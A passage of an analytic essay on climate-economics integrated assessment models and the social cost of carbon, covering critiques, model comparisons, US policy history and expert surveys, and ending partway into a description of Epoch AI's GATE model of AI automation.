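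Modellers can also learn something by working out what their assumptions imply. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018) found that once economic growth in DICE is very fast, faster growth adds little warming, because the world runs out of fossil fuels. Nobody enters that result directly; it follows from combining assumptions about growth, emissions and fuel reserves. Nordhaus defends the models mainly on these grounds. Barrage and Nordhaus argue that linking the fields becomes more important as knowledge advances in each one.

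Pindyck credits Nordhaus's early models with helping economists understand how emissions build up and how warming might affect incomes, and he considers them useful for teaching. But he argues that a model can give a coherent account without providing a way to determine the numbers in it.

### How much choice the evidence leaves

Pindyck's main example is the gap between Nordhaus and Stern. He writes that if they had swapped assumptions, they would have swapped conclusions too. He also quotes a colleague who boasted of being able to make a model tie shoelaces. Pindyck maintains that the modeller decides which inputs count as reasonable, but this is inconsistent with a footnote in which he agrees with critics that Stern's assumptions about warming, damage, costs and discounting were generally outside the consensus range. If there is a consensus range, modellers can't defend just any input,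 although the range may still be too wide to be useful.

Weyant's defence that much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in the science does not answer this objection, because those gaps are why Pindyck distrusts the numbers. A more direct reply, in Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, is that the models draw on detailed studies of particular sectors, such as farming and energy, and that Pindyck himself endorses such studies. Part of the DICE damage function does rest on them, but the 0.5% that Barrage and Nordhaus added by judgement and the curve beyond 4 °C do not.

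Metcalf and Stock (2015), in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, find it encouraging that there are only a few most important uncertainties: climate sensitivity, damages, catastrophes and the discount rate. They expected research to improve the damage estimates substantially, but saw little chance of an early agreement on discounting. Their optimism about damages looks premature, because Bilal and Känzig have since estimated that one degree of warming would reduce output by more than 20%, far above most earlier estimates.

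Gillingham and colleagues tested how much the results of six IAMs vary when population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity stay within ranges that have some support. Each modelling team ran its model 125 times, once for every combination of five values for each input. A million runs of the larger models would have taken far too long, so the researchers fitted a simple formula to each model's results and fed a million random sets of inputs through it. To check the formula, they ran the full FUND model a million times. The formula reproduced the average and spread of most results to within about 1%, but was much less accurate for damages.

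Only three of the six models calculate a social cost of carbon. The table gives the median for each in 2005 dollars, with the range that contains the middle 90% of results in brackets. WITCH has 13 regions and a detailed energy sector.

| | Warming by 2100 | SCC for 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | 3.8 °C (2.3 to 5.9) | $18 ($5 to $51) |
| WITCH | 3.7 °C (2.6 to 5.0) | $15 ($9 to $24) |
| FUND | 3.6 °C (2.6 to 5.1) | $2 ($0.40 to $7) |

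The models nearly agree about warming, but FUND's range for the social cost of carbon (SCC) ends below the point where WITCH's begins. Someone who used only FUND would be confident that the SCC was under $10, while someone who used only WITCH would be almost as confident that it was over $9. Gillingham and colleagues found that the spread of the models' averages was 26% of the total spread of results for warming and 80% for the SCC. They conclude that uncertainty about the inputs generally matters more than the choice of model, but the SCC, which is the figure in dispute, is the exception.

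They attribute FUND's low price to its damage function. The median price in DICE is almost nine times the median in FUND, which is not so far from the fifteenfold difference between DICE-2023's prices at discount rates of 1% and 5%. This undermines Pindyck's argument that the choice of model hardly matters once the discount rate is settled. But it strengthens his broader case, because it means that experienced modellers can read the literature on damages and come to very different conclusions.

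The agreement about warming is also weaker than it looks. All the models start from a climate sensitivity close to 3 °C, and Gillingham and colleagues suspect that teams brought their central results closer together by revising their models after earlier comparisons. The equations still differ, so raising climate sensitivity by 1 °C adds about 1 °C to the warming by 2100 in some models and only about 0.4 °C in others.

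Productivity growth had the largest influence on most results, because small differences compound. Gillingham and colleagues gave it a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points a year. If growth is faster by that amount, people are about 2.7 times as rich after 90 years as they would otherwise be. Raising population growth by one standard deviation makes the population only 22% larger. The 1.12 figure came from a survey sent to 25 economists, 13 of whom gave complete answers. A statistical analysis of past growth supports it with a similar range, but the evidence is thin given how much the figure affects the results.

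Pindyck exaggerates when he says a modeller can get almost any result, provided the discount rate and the damage function are fixed. Under those conditions, only one run of DICE in a thousand gave a price above $114. But Gillingham and colleagues did not vary damages, because half the models do not include them. A modeller who is free to choose both the damage function and the discount rate can cite published research for a price of $2 or $1,200, which is close enough to "almost any result" to be worrying. In a small model, the choice is at least easy to find. Anyone can see which discount rate Barrage and Nordhaus used and run DICE with another.

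Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021), in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*, argue that results this sensitive are of very limited use. They quote Nordhaus's 2018 finding that the best policy lets warming exceed 3 °C by 2100, and reply that other plausible inputs lead to something close to the Paris targets. The figure in DICE-2023 is lower, at 2.6 °C. If the harm from a ton of emissions really does depend heavily on how rich people are in 2100, a good model has to show that. But it is a mistake to report one best temperature, or one carbon price, as if the alternatives were much less plausible.

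### Random inputs and unknown equations

Monte Carlo simulation lets a modeller use a range of values for each input instead of a single one, but Pindyck objects that the results still depend on the damage function the modeller assumes. Suppose two damage functions both give a loss of 3.1% of output at 3 °C, but the loss rises with the square of the temperature in one and with the cube in the other. At 6 °C, the first gives a loss of 12.5% and the second 25%. If there is a 90% chance of 3 °C and a 10% chance of 6 °C, the expected loss is 4.1% with the square and 5.3% with the cube. A million random draws would estimate either figure very precisely but would not show which is right.

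A model's results can also depend on the choice of probability distribution. Pindyck took three plausible distributions for future warming and adjusted them to have the same mean and variance, but they still implied very different amounts that people should pay to avoid the warming. The mean and variance do not determine how likely extreme warming is, and extreme warming can account for much of the expected harm.

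The US government's working group shows how this can happen. For each discount rate, it ran three models with five scenarios and 10,000 random values of climate sensitivity, for a total of 150,000 runs. It then reported a high figure to represent severe outcomes. Metcalf and Stock, who defend the group's work, concede that this figure came from feeding high climate sensitivities into the models' ordinary damage functions, which do not adequately represent mass extinctions or the loss of land to melting ice sheets. The runs thoroughly covered the uncertainty about climate sensitivity but hardly addressed the uncertainty about the damage equations.

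Pindyck goes too far in concluding that such exercises teach us nothing. The simulation works out what a set of beliefs implies, which people are bad at doing in their heads, especially when growth compounds over a century. Gillingham and colleagues treat their probabilities as degrees of belief, meaning the odds at which informed scientists would bet. On this view, there is no correct distribution for the modeller to find.

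A simulation can also show which uncertainties matter most. When Gillingham and colleagues made productivity growth 50% more uncertain, the spread of damages in 2100 grew by about 80%. Making climate sensitivity 50% more uncertain widened the spread by less than 5%. Few people would have guessed that the difference was so large. However, this ranking holds only for these models' equations, and a steeper damage function would probably make climate sensitivity more important.

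### The authority of a computer model

Pindyck's most serious accusation, which concerns honesty, is that IAMs give policy opinions a "veneer of scientific legitimacy". He compares the dispute over IAMs to an older one in which Nordhaus was the critic.

In the early 1970s Jay Forrester published a computer model of the world economy, and Donella Meadows and colleagues used a similar one in *The Limits to Growth*. Both seemed to show that growth would exhaust the earth's resources and end in collapse. Nordhaus attacked Forrester's model in 1973, in an article subtitled "Measurement Without Data", and returned to the subject in 1992. As Pindyck retells it, the models were a simple argument about finite resources with some growth rates added. They did not account for prices, which rise when a resource becomes scarce and lead people to use less of it and look for substitutes. But because they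 needed a computer, they seemed scientific and people trusted them.

Pindyck does not put IAMs on the same level, because their builders generally try to follow climate science and economics. Still, DICE leaves out a similar mechanism, since a high carbon price in the model does not make clean energy cheaper.

The comparison is also a reason to write models down. Nordhaus could identify what was missing from Forrester's argument because Forrester had published his equations. He would have found it much harder to refute a famous scientist who had only a strong intuition that the world was running out of copper. Pindyck's complaint that IAMs are black boxes applies more to the large ones than to DICE, which is small enough for an outsider to read in full.

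The harm done by this borrowed authority is less clear. Metcalf and Stock knew of no major US regulation up to 2015 that had depended on the value of the SCC, as energy savings or health benefits were usually enough to justify the rules. Stern and colleagues describe a much larger influence, on carbon tax proposals and on the IPCC's reports about policy, and add that some fossil fuel companies have used the models to argue for weaker action. Both accounts may be right, since the models could have shaped ideas about a reasonable carbon price without determining whether any particular rule was adopted.

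### Why officials use a figure anyway

Metcalf and Stock defend the models on the grounds that governments need a value for carbon emissions. When an agency compares the costs and benefits of a rule, leaving emissions out has the same effect as valuing them at zero.

In 2006 the US highway safety agency left the value of cutting carbon dioxide emissions out of its analysis of fuel economy standards because it considered that value too uncertain. A federal court rejected this in 2008, finding that the value was "certainly not zero". The Bureau of Land Management later removed the climate costs from its analysis of a coal mine expansion in Colorado, apparently after one of its economists called the social cost of carbon controversial. In 2014 a judge found that decision arbitrary as well.

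Metcalf and Stock conclude that the official SCC should come from a continuing process. They want the government to use the best available science, publish a method that others can repeat, revise the figure regularly, submit it to outside experts and shield it from political pressure. They doubt that a panel of experts working without IAMs could meet these standards, and ask whether its members would be allowed to use Excel but not DICE. That objection doesn't apply to the version of the proposal that Pindyck published in 2015, which lets experts consult any model they like. But outsiders would still find it hard to reproduce a panel's figure or find out why it had changed.

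This defence works against anyone who would put the cost at zero until scientists know more, but it does not show that $66 is close to the truth. An official who has to decide today may be right to use the best available estimate even if nobody knows whether it is accurate. The process has also not kept politics out, since the official figure has changed with each administration.

### Value judgements inside technical choices

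Frisch (2013), in *Modeling climate policies*, uses philosophical arguments to reach a conclusion close to Pindyck's. He thinks IAMs may be useful as "toy models" but that using them to find the best policy is highly problematic, partly because some of their assumptions express the modeller's own values. Tavoni and Valente (2022), in *Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Modeling of Climate Change*, similarly believe that the models' ethical components are more uncertain and less well understood than the physical and economic ones.

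The discount rate is the obvious example of a modeller's assumption, and the easiest to deal with because everyone knows it is there. In the doctoral thesis *Modeling climate change impacts at the science-policy boundary* (2017; one chapter co-written with Tobias Krueger), Beck identifies value judgements in choices that look purely technical.

A modeller has to decide how many regions to divide the world into. If the regions are few and large, the model averages the incomes of rich and poor people in each, so a loss that would ruin the poorest hardly shows. A single global carbon price charges the same for a tonne of emissions from cooking a meal as for a tonne from a private jet. Both tonnes have the same effect on the climate, but some philosophers think a fair policy should treat them differently.

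The modeller must also decide what to leave out. Warming will probably cause or worsen violent conflicts, but there is little evidence about how many. Leaving conflict out makes a model more reliable in one respect, because the remaining equations have better support. But it also counts the harm to future victims of those conflicts as zero, the same mistake the judge found in the coal mine analysis. The 0.5% that Barrage and Nordhaus add for omitted effects can be criticised as a guess, but it is probably a better guess than zero.

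Some of these judgements concern the goal. Beck and Krueger describe a model from 2008 whose planner must keep the chance of an irreversible collapse of the Atlantic circulation below a fixed limit. The planner in DICE will accept any risk if the gain in consumption is large enough. Neither rule is neutral, and climate science cannot settle which is better.

Stern and colleagues point out that standard IAMs assume that greenhouse gases are the only important market failure, or that governments have already corrected all the others. Under that assumption, a carbon price is almost all that climate policy needs. If banks are also reluctant to lend to new industries, or inventors cannot capture the benefits of their discoveries, governments may need other policies as well. An economist who uses DICE to argue that a carbon price is enough has therefore assumed much of the conclusion.

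The least visible value judgements in a model are often the hardest to correct. A user who disagrees with the discount rate in DICE can change one number, but one who objects to its single region or the absence of conflict has to build a different model.

Beck and Krueger also suspect that old choices become norms. Nordhaus's early estimates put the cost of climate change at 1–2% of output. By 1996 other researchers were complaining that this figure had become the standard for judging whether new results were reasonable. If editors and funders expect results near an established figure, modellers who produce such results will find it easier to publish and get grants, and the figure will seem better supported than it is.

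This is plausible, but Beck and Krueger acknowledge that nobody has yet done the historical research needed to show that it happened. Some signs suggest that it did. DICE still uses a damage function with the same basic form as in earlier versions, and teams seem to have revised their models after comparing results. But the loss in DICE at 3 °C has risen to 3.1%, and a leading economics journal has published Bilal and Känzig's much larger estimate, so if 1–2% was once a norm, it has not prevented very different results.

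In interviews, modellers admitted that many things besides theory and data influence their choices. Beck still considers IAMs a useful but imperfect tool for assessing policy, whereas Pindyck concludes that they are nearly useless. Beck's view depends on modellers being open about uncertain and value-laden assumptions and presenting their results as conditional on them.

### Thirty years of DICE projections

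A record of successful predictions would be good evidence that a model does more than return its maker's opinions. In their 2023 working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus compare the original DICE of 1992 with the new version. The 2015 figures in the right-hand column reflect what happened. The others are projections under current policy, and some differ slightly from those published in 2024.

| | DICE-1992 | DICE-2023 |
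|---|---|---|
| Warming by 2015 | 1.17 °C | 1.15 °C |
| Carbon dioxide in 2015 (parts per million) | 399 | 402 |
| Industrial emissions in 2015 (billion tons) | 42.3 | 36.5 |
| World output in 2015 (trillions of 2019 dollars) | 41.9 | 118.3 |
| Warming by 2100 | 3.3 °C | 4.0 °C |
| World output in 2100 (trillions of 2019 dollars) | 109 | 774 |
| SCC | $18 | $61 |

The 1992 projection of temperature was very accurate, but the test was not very hard. Carbon dioxide stood at about 354 parts per million in 1990 and was rising by about 1.5 a year. A straight line from there would have reached about 392 in 2015, ten below the true figure. The model also projected emissions 16% too high and a concentration slightly too low, which suggests that two errors partly cancelled out.

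DICE-1992 projected only about a third of the 2015 output given in DICE-2023, largely because the method of converting currencies has changed. That change affects emissions much less, because a modeller who counts fewer dollars of output will also estimate more emissions per dollar. DICE-1992 could therefore be far off on output and still fairly close on emissions.

The change in measurement should affect growth rates less. Between 2015 and 2100, output grows by about 1.1% a year in DICE-1992 and 2.2% in DICE-2023. Barrage and Nordhaus cite *The Limits to Growth* as an example of the period's pessimism about growth. Nordhaus had been attacking that school of thought since 1973, yet the growth forecast in DICE-1992 was pessimistic too.

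DICE did well on the quantities that physics and past emissions largely determine, but badly on the one that depends on an economic forecast. That matters for the price of carbon because economic growth had the most influence of the three inputs that Gillingham and colleagues tested. The comparison does not test the damage function or the discount rate.

The rise in the SCC from $18 to $61 is harder to interpret. The 1992 model did not calculate an SCC, so Barrage and Nordhaus ran it again to get the lower figure. They describe the increase as a sign of improving scientific understanding of damages, discount rates and output, and leave later research to work out how much each contributed. Some of the changes follow new evidence. Barrage and Nordhaus lowered the discount rate because market interest rates had fallen, and raised the damages partly because of new work on tipping points. But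 using market rates is itself a choice, and they also increased the adjustment they make by judgement.

Revising a model over thirty years is better than never changing it, as defenders can point out, and this fits Metcalf and Stock's view of the SCC as a process. But revisions make an estimate more accurate only if something corrects its errors. A weather forecaster can check a forecast against the next day's weather, while Nordhaus has had no comparable way to check whether $61 is more accurate than $18.

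### Why no event can confirm the price

Even with a perfect record of temperatures, incomes and deaths since 2020, economists in 2300 could not look up the harm done by a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. To calculate the social cost of carbon (SCC), they would have to compare that record with a history in which someone emitted one ton less, which they could not observe. Temperatures in the two histories would differ by less than a trillionth of a degree, too little for any instrument to detect.

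Economists might do better by estimating the harm from all emissions together, but they would need a model of how the world would have developed without the warming. That model would raise many of the same questions as DICE. Dividing the total harm by the number of tons would also give only the average harm per ton, not the harm from one more ton. Finally, they would have to decide how much a loss in 2150 should have counted for people in 2020, which they could not learn from any record of events.

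Events can still count against a carbon price by showing that the assumptions behind it are wrong. DICE-2023 puts the loss at 2 °C of warming at 1.4% of output. If the world reached 2 °C and careful studies found a loss of 10%, the damage function would be wrong and the price would almost certainly be too low. A finding of 1.4% would be good evidence for that one point on the damage function, but the price would still depend on the rest of the function, on growth over the following centuries and on the discount rate.

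## Do specialist modules or expert surveys do better?

Climate scientists can check the physics in the models that produce carbon prices, and they have found mistakes, but no event can confirm the prices themselves. Specialists could improve on the old models by rebuilding each part of the calculation from the best research in their own field, as the US National Academies recommended in 2017. Alternatively, researchers could skip the modelling and ask experts for the carbon price, as Pindyck proposed.

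### Errors in the physics

Calel and Stainforth (2017), in *On the physics of three integrated assessment models*, fed the same radiative forcing into the temperature equations of DICE, FUND and PAGE. This removed differences in the economics and the carbon cycle, so the models should have projected nearly the same warming. On the path with the highest emissions, their projections differed by up to 0.39 °C in 2100 and 1.61 °C in 2300.

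Most of the gap came from the numbers in the equations. For the energy needed to warm the earth's surface by 1 °C, all three models used values between 1.4 and 1.7 billion joules per square metre. The study that Calel and Stainforth use for comparison has a central estimate of 0.8 billion. Its margin of error includes the models' figures, but they are all on the high side, which makes the modelled planet warm more slowly.

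Between the 2010 and 2013 versions of DICE, the deep ocean's heat capacity fell by 70%. Calel and Stainforth could find no physical reason for the change, which seems to have been a side effect of calibration. It was easy to miss because DICE combined several physical quantities into single coefficients. An oceanographer would probably have noticed it at once if the heat capacity had been a separate number.

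These differences can matter for policy. On the high-emissions path, with Nordhaus's damage function, the gap between the highest and lowest damage estimates was 0.2% of the present value of future output at a discount rate of 5%, and 6.6% at a rate of 2%. Calel and Stainforth accept that the discount rate and the damage function may matter more, but disagreements about physics should be easier to resolve.

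Dietz, Rezai and colleagues (2021), in *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?*, found that many economic models put too long a delay between emissions and warming and leave out carbon-cycle feedbacks, such as the weakening of natural sinks. Both faults make the recommended carbon price too low. The delay also makes the discount rate seem more important than it is, because discounting matters more the later a loss occurs. CESifo's summary under the same title adds that some of the models overestimate warming, which gives the false impression that the Paris targets are impossible to meet.

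In the most detailed check, *The climate in climate economics* (Folini, Kübler and colleagues, 2022), a climate scientist and three economists compared DICE-2016 with large climate models in simple experiments. One experiment releases 100 billion tons of carbon at once and tracks how much stays in the air. Another instantly quadruples atmospheric carbon dioxide and tracks the warming. DICE-2016 left too much carbon in the air but warmed too slowly in response.

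Without climate policy, these two errors partly cancelled out, and DICE's projected temperatures were within the range of the large models. With the best policy, the errors no longer cancelled out, and DICE projected more warming than Folini and colleagues got even when they calibrated it to an unusually sensitive climate model. DICE is designed to compare these two cases, but a modeller who checked only the one without policy would have found nothing wrong.

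When Folini and colleagues recalibrated DICE-2016 to the average of the large climate models, the social cost of carbon (SCC) hardly changed, but projected long-term warming fell by about 1 °C and the SCC became much less sensitive to the discount rate. The original model's SCC was therefore reasonable partly by luck.

Dietz and his co-authors recommended replacing the climate modules in economic models. Folini and colleagues disagree, because the equations in DICE-2016 work well enough with better numbers. Barrage and Nordhaus replaced them in DICE-2023, taking the four-reservoir carbon cycle and the two-part temperature equation from FaIR, a small climate model that climate scientists built to imitate much larger ones. They had good reason to, since new numbers alone would not have made the old carbon cycle absorb a smaller share of emissions as the world warms.

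Better physics still does not give a single answer. Folini and colleagues also calibrated DICE to large climate models at the extremes of what climate scientists consider plausible, and with a quadratic damage function, the SCC varied by a factor of four. Correcting the errors removes differences that nobody could defend, but climate scientists still disagree with each other. The discount rate matters more, because carbon prices in DICE-2023, which already has the new physics, vary fifteenfold between discount rates of 1% and 5%.

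### The official price before the redesign

At first, US agencies chose their own values for carbon. In 2008, after losing in court, the highway safety agency proposed $7 a ton. Metcalf and Stock report that this was the average of zero and $14, a value the agency based on IPCC estimates.

The Interagency Working Group ended this practice in 2010 by running DICE, FUND and PAGE with common inputs and giving the three models equal weight. Its members therefore didn't have to decide which model was right, much as using a 3% discount rate let them avoid settling the argument about discounting. But the climate modules in all three models warmed too slowly, and averaging the results could not correct an error they shared.

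The group later asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, how to update its estimates. In a 2017 report, the Academies recommended replacing the three ready-made models with one framework made of four modules. One module would cover population, the economy and emissions, and the others would cover the climate, damages and discounting. Each would draw on current research in its field, and specialists could replace one without rebuilding the others.

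In the same year, President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its figures. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept using similar models but counted only harm inside the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, the EPA's 2019 analysis of a power plant rule used values from $1 a ton at a discount rate of 7% to $8 at 3%. The working group's central estimate, also at 3%, had been over $40. So most of the drop came from leaving out harm to other countries, and the higher discount rate removed most of what was left.

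President Biden re-established the group in 2021. It brought back the old estimates, adjusted for inflation, while it worked on new ones. The most commonly cited figure was $51.

### A model built by specialists

Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) applied the National Academies' advice in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*. Their model, GIVE, has 24 authors, including statisticians, climate scientists and health researchers as well as economists.

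The population projections extend the United Nations' statistical method to 2300, with changes suggested by a panel of nine demographers. The economic growth projections come from a statistical model whose results the researchers reweighted using a formal survey of experts. The 90% range for average growth in income per person between 2020 and 2300 is 0.17% to 2.7% a year. Income per person in 2300 would be about 1.6 times its 2020 level at the bottom of the range and about 1,700 times at the top.

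GIVE models warming using FaIR with 2,237 sets of parameters, and a separate module calculates sea-level rise. The damage module covers four kinds of harm. Temperature-related deaths account for $90 of the price, farming for $84, energy used in buildings for $9 and coasts for $2. Coastal damage is small partly because the module assumes that each stretch of coast adapts in the cheapest way, with full foresight, which real governments are unlikely to manage.

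Rennert and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times. Their preferred estimate of the social cost of carbon dioxide is $185 a ton, with a 5–95% range of $44 to $413. Much of the uncertainty comes from farming, which could add $263 to the estimate, or take $23 off it if warming and extra carbon dioxide help crops.

The range covers only what the model includes, which leaves out biodiversity, conflict, migration, the effect of heat on work and most tipping points. Rennert and colleagues therefore regard $185 as conservative. In *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon*, Nordqvist (2026) newly estimates one of the missing items, lost productivity among workers in the heat. A modular design makes it easier to include such a study. But before adding $41 to $185, researchers would need to check that both figures use the same discount rate and growth forecasts, and that they do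 not count the same harm twice.

### How much of the increase came from science

Rennert and colleagues traced the rise from $44, the price in DICE-2016, to $185. Updating the climate module and the projections of population, growth and emissions raised the price to $59, with a 3% discount rate and the DICE-2016 damage function. The rest of the increase came from changing the damages and the discount rate, as the table shows.

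| | 3% discount rate | 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| DICE-2016 damage function | $59 | $152 |
| GIVE's four damage studies | $80 | $185 |

Rennert and colleagues changed the damages first, which added $21, and then the discount rate, which added $105. In this order, discounting accounts for 74% of the total rise, the new damage studies for 15% and everything else for 11%. The shares depend on the order because each change multiplies the effect of the other. Changing the discount rate first would have made its share 66% and that of the damage studies 23%.

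The 2% discount rate also has some basis in evidence. Rennert and colleagues chose it because interest rates had fallen for decades and because it was the typical answer in a survey of economists. The fall in interest rates is a fact, but using interest rates to weigh harm to later generations is a moral choice. Some of the 11% also comes from a new method of discounting. The working group had used a fixed rate however rich people became, whereas in GIVE the rate rises and falls with growth, as in the Ramsey rule.

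The EPA published its own redesigned estimates in 2023, using GIVE's damage studies as one of three damage modules. Its central figure for emissions in 2020 was $190, at a discount rate of 2%. Its figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the science contributed. At a rate of 2.5%, the Congressional Research Service lists the working group's 2021 price for emissions in 2030 as $89 and the EPA's as $140. The new modules and the new discounting method therefore raised the price by a little over half at the same rate. Lowering the rate from 2.5% to 1.5% raised the price from $140 to $380.

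A large scientific effort arguably affected the price less than a change of one percentage point in the discount rate would. The effort was still worthwhile, because the old estimate relied on damage studies that were often decades old and on physics known to be wrong, and nobody could have known in advance that correcting them would change the price by less than a factor of two.

### How the government dropped the figure

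The new price had little time to influence policy. In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group again and told the EPA to consider removing the SCC from all federal decisions. In May 2025, the White House told agencies in a memo that the occasions for putting a dollar value on emissions would be "few to none". Under the memo, even if a court requires an agency to estimate how many tons of greenhouse gas a decision will cause, the agency should not convert the tons into dollars.

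The memo gives uncertainty as the reason, citing future growth, population, technology and the discount rate, all of which Pindyck or other critics had raised. It also cites uncertainty about whether greenhouse gases are changing the climate at all, which is not a serious question in climate science. Pindyck wanted a better way to estimate the price, whereas the memo calls for leaving it out.

Agencies have followed the new policy. According to E&E News' *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*, when the EPA analyzed its plan to repeal carbon limits for power plants, it put no monetary value on the damage from the extra emissions and focused on the economic benefits of repeal.

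In February 2026 the agency went further and abolished greenhouse gas standards for new vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* explains that the EPA no longer believes the law allows it to set such standards to address global climate change. The EPA estimates the savings at more than $1.3 trillion. In September, Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* described a further repeal as groundwork for abandoning climate regulation, though it was unclear whether the courts would allow that. As of late 2026, the federal government has no common price for carbon and a shrinking number of rules in which it could use one.

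None of this followed from new evidence about damages. When Rennert and colleagues wrote in 2022, US agencies had used the SCC in more than 60 major regulations, and environmental agencies in Germany, Canada and Mexico used it too. Better science in the modules made the estimate easier to defend scientifically, but it could not make officials want to put a price on carbon emissions.

### Asking the experts directly

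Nordhaus surveyed experts long before Pindyck proposed it. About half of the 19 specialists in his 1994 survey were economists, and the rest came from other social sciences, the natural sciences and engineering. He described three paths of warming and asked how much each would reduce world output. He also asked how likely each was to cause a disaster, which he defined as a loss of at least a quarter of world income.

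For 3 °C of warming by 2090, the median answer was a loss of 1.9% of output and the mean was 3.6%. For 6 °C by the same date, the median was 5.5% and the mean was 10.4%. The means are much higher because a few people gave very large figures. Without the highest answer, 62%, the mean for 6 °C would have been about 7.5%.

The large answers came mostly from natural scientists, who also thought a disaster far more likely than mainstream economists did. Nordhaus had told everyone how much warming to assume, so the disagreement was about what that warming would do to people, a question neither group had studied in full. Economists tended to think that a modern economy can adapt to most things, while natural scientists tended to think that it depends on ecosystems nobody can replace.

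Pindyck published a much larger survey in 2019, with answers from several hundred economists and climate scientists who had written about climate change. He asked how likely warming was to reduce world output by various amounts, including 20% or more, if governments took no new action. He also asked how far emissions would have to fall to prevent an extreme loss. He then calculated an average SCC from the answers using the method he had already proposed, which divides the harm avoided by the emissions avoided.

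The result was $200 a ton or more, and the climate scientists' answers implied a higher price than the economists'. When Pindyck removed the most extreme answers and kept only people who were confident in their answers, the price fell to between $80 and $100. A few extreme answers can raise the average this much. If nine experts' answers imply $80 and a tenth expert's imply $1,280, the average is $200.

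It is hard to say whether to remove the tenth expert, who may have made a slip or misread the question about emissions. But Pindyck himself thinks the small chance of a catastrophe should drive climate policy, and an expert who takes that chance seriously will look like an outlier. Selecting experts for confidence has a similar problem, since people can be confident without knowing more. The wide spread of answers also suggests that Pindyck had been too optimistic that experts would agree on how likely large losses are.

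In 2015, Peter Howard and Derek Sylvan surveyed only economists who had published on climate change in leading journals. Of the 1,103 they invited, 365 replied. About half of the respondents thought the official price at the time, $37, was too low, and fewer than one in ten thought it was too high. For Nordhaus's case of 3 °C by 2090, they expected on average a loss of about 10% of output and saw more than a 20% chance of losing a quarter or more. The averages in Nordhaus's mixed group had been 3.6% and about 5%.

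In a second survey, published in 2021, 738 of 2,169 economists replied. They expected climate change to cost about 5% of world output by 2075 if warming continued on its current trend. This is lower than the 10%, but the questions were different. The economists had not become less worried, since 74% agreed that immediate and drastic action was necessary, up from 50% in 2015.

The views of economists who study climate change have therefore moved somewhat closer to those of natural scientists. The economists may have learned from twenty years of damage studies, or people who worry about the climate may have become more likely to enter the field or answer a survey about it. In each survey, about two thirds of those invited did not reply.

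Climate scientists still expect larger losses than economists do. The University of Exeter and Carbon Tracker based a damage function on the judgement of 68 climate scientists. It gives a loss of at least 44% of output at 3 °C, more than four times the average in the 2015 survey of economists. When two fields disagree this much, the average for a mixed panel depends mainly on how many people the organiser invites from each. If economists expect a loss of 10% and climate scientists 50%, a panel of nine economists and one climate scientist will average 14% and an equal panel will average 30%, although nobody on either panel expects a loss of that size.

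### Who knows how the fields connect?

Errors are easier to correct in specialist modules than in expert surveys. Once Folini and colleagues had shown that DICE-2016 left too much carbon in the air, there was little to dispute, because climate scientists have standard tests and accept the results. If an expert says in a survey that 3 °C of warming would reduce output by 50%, there is no coefficient to check. But a survey can reveal that two professions hold very different views, which a model with one damage function can't show.

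Knowledge of how the fields affect one another is harder to obtain. Some of it is missing only because specialists do not know that anyone needs it. Calel and Stainforth point out that oceanographers could probably work out the heat capacities that DICE requires quite easily from data they already have. In such cases, the person who joins the fields contributes by asking the relevant specialists for what the model needs.

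Other links depend on choices that specialist knowledge can't settle. Health researchers supplied GIVE's estimates of how many people will die as temperatures rise. To turn deaths into dollars, the model values a death in the United States in 2020 at about $10 million and adjusts that figure in proportion to each country's income per person. A death in a country with a tenth of American income per person therefore counts as about $1 million. The $90 that deaths add to the price depends on this rule as much as on the medical evidence. Economists can explain why the rule exists, but medical research can't show that it is right, and many people would reject it on moral grounds.

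When a team divides the work among modules, it can also lose the links between them. GIVE calculates four kinds of harm in separate modules and adds them up, so a failed harvest costs money but does not cause a war or raise the number of deaths. GIVE also fixes the path of emissions before its climate module runs, so warming cannot lower emissions by reducing output, as it does in DICE.

Metcalf and Stock knew of no IAM that calculates how governments respond to climate damage. GIVE partly fills this gap by using experts' forecasts of emissions, which include the effects of any policies they expect. But the model combines those forecasts at random with different climates, so governments do no more about warming in a run where it is very fast than in one where it is slow. The experts might well have forecast different emissions for the two cases.

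In the same survey, the emissions experts also estimated how their forecasts would change if the economy grew faster or slower, and GIVE uses these answers to keep growth and emissions consistent. This is more informative than asking for a final price, because the question is about one relationship and other researchers can compare the answers with how emissions have responded to growth in the past. A survey could similarly ask experts how governments would react to 3 °C of warming. That would at least make the assumption explicit, but researchers couldn't compare the answers with a past record, since no government has faced a world that warm.

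## How do models of AI combine fields?

Anyone who models advanced AI also lacks a past record, because no economy has yet had machines that could do every job. Economists and AI researchers have still built models of what such machines would do. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) built one of these, *GATE*, at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. They call it an "integrated assessment model for AI automation", a description taken from climate economics.

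### GATE's loop from investment to automation

GATE has three modules. The first draws on computer science and converts money into effective compute, which is the calculation available for AI, adjusted for software improvements. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. If a better algorithm does the same job with half the operations, effective compute doubles.

change in C = (growth rate of S) × C − 0.3 × C + I × H × S

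C is effective compute, S is software efficiency, H is the number of operations a dollar of hardware performs in a year, and I is investment in new hardware. The 0.3 is the share of hardware that fails or becomes obsolete each year. Better software increases the effective compute of every chip already in use, while better hardware helps only when someone buys new chips.

Research raises both H and S, but with diminishing returns. For software, the equation is:

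growth rate of S = 0.0307 × S^(−0.32) × R^0.14

R is yearly spending on software research. It starts at $5 billion, and at that level software efficiency grows 70% a year. Doubling the spending raises that growth rate by about a tenth. Once software is ten times as efficient, the same spending improves it half as fast. GATE also caps both kinds of efficiency.

The second module turns compute into automation. With the default settings, rounded slightly, the share of tasks that AI can do is:

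f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log X − 30.5) ÷ 6

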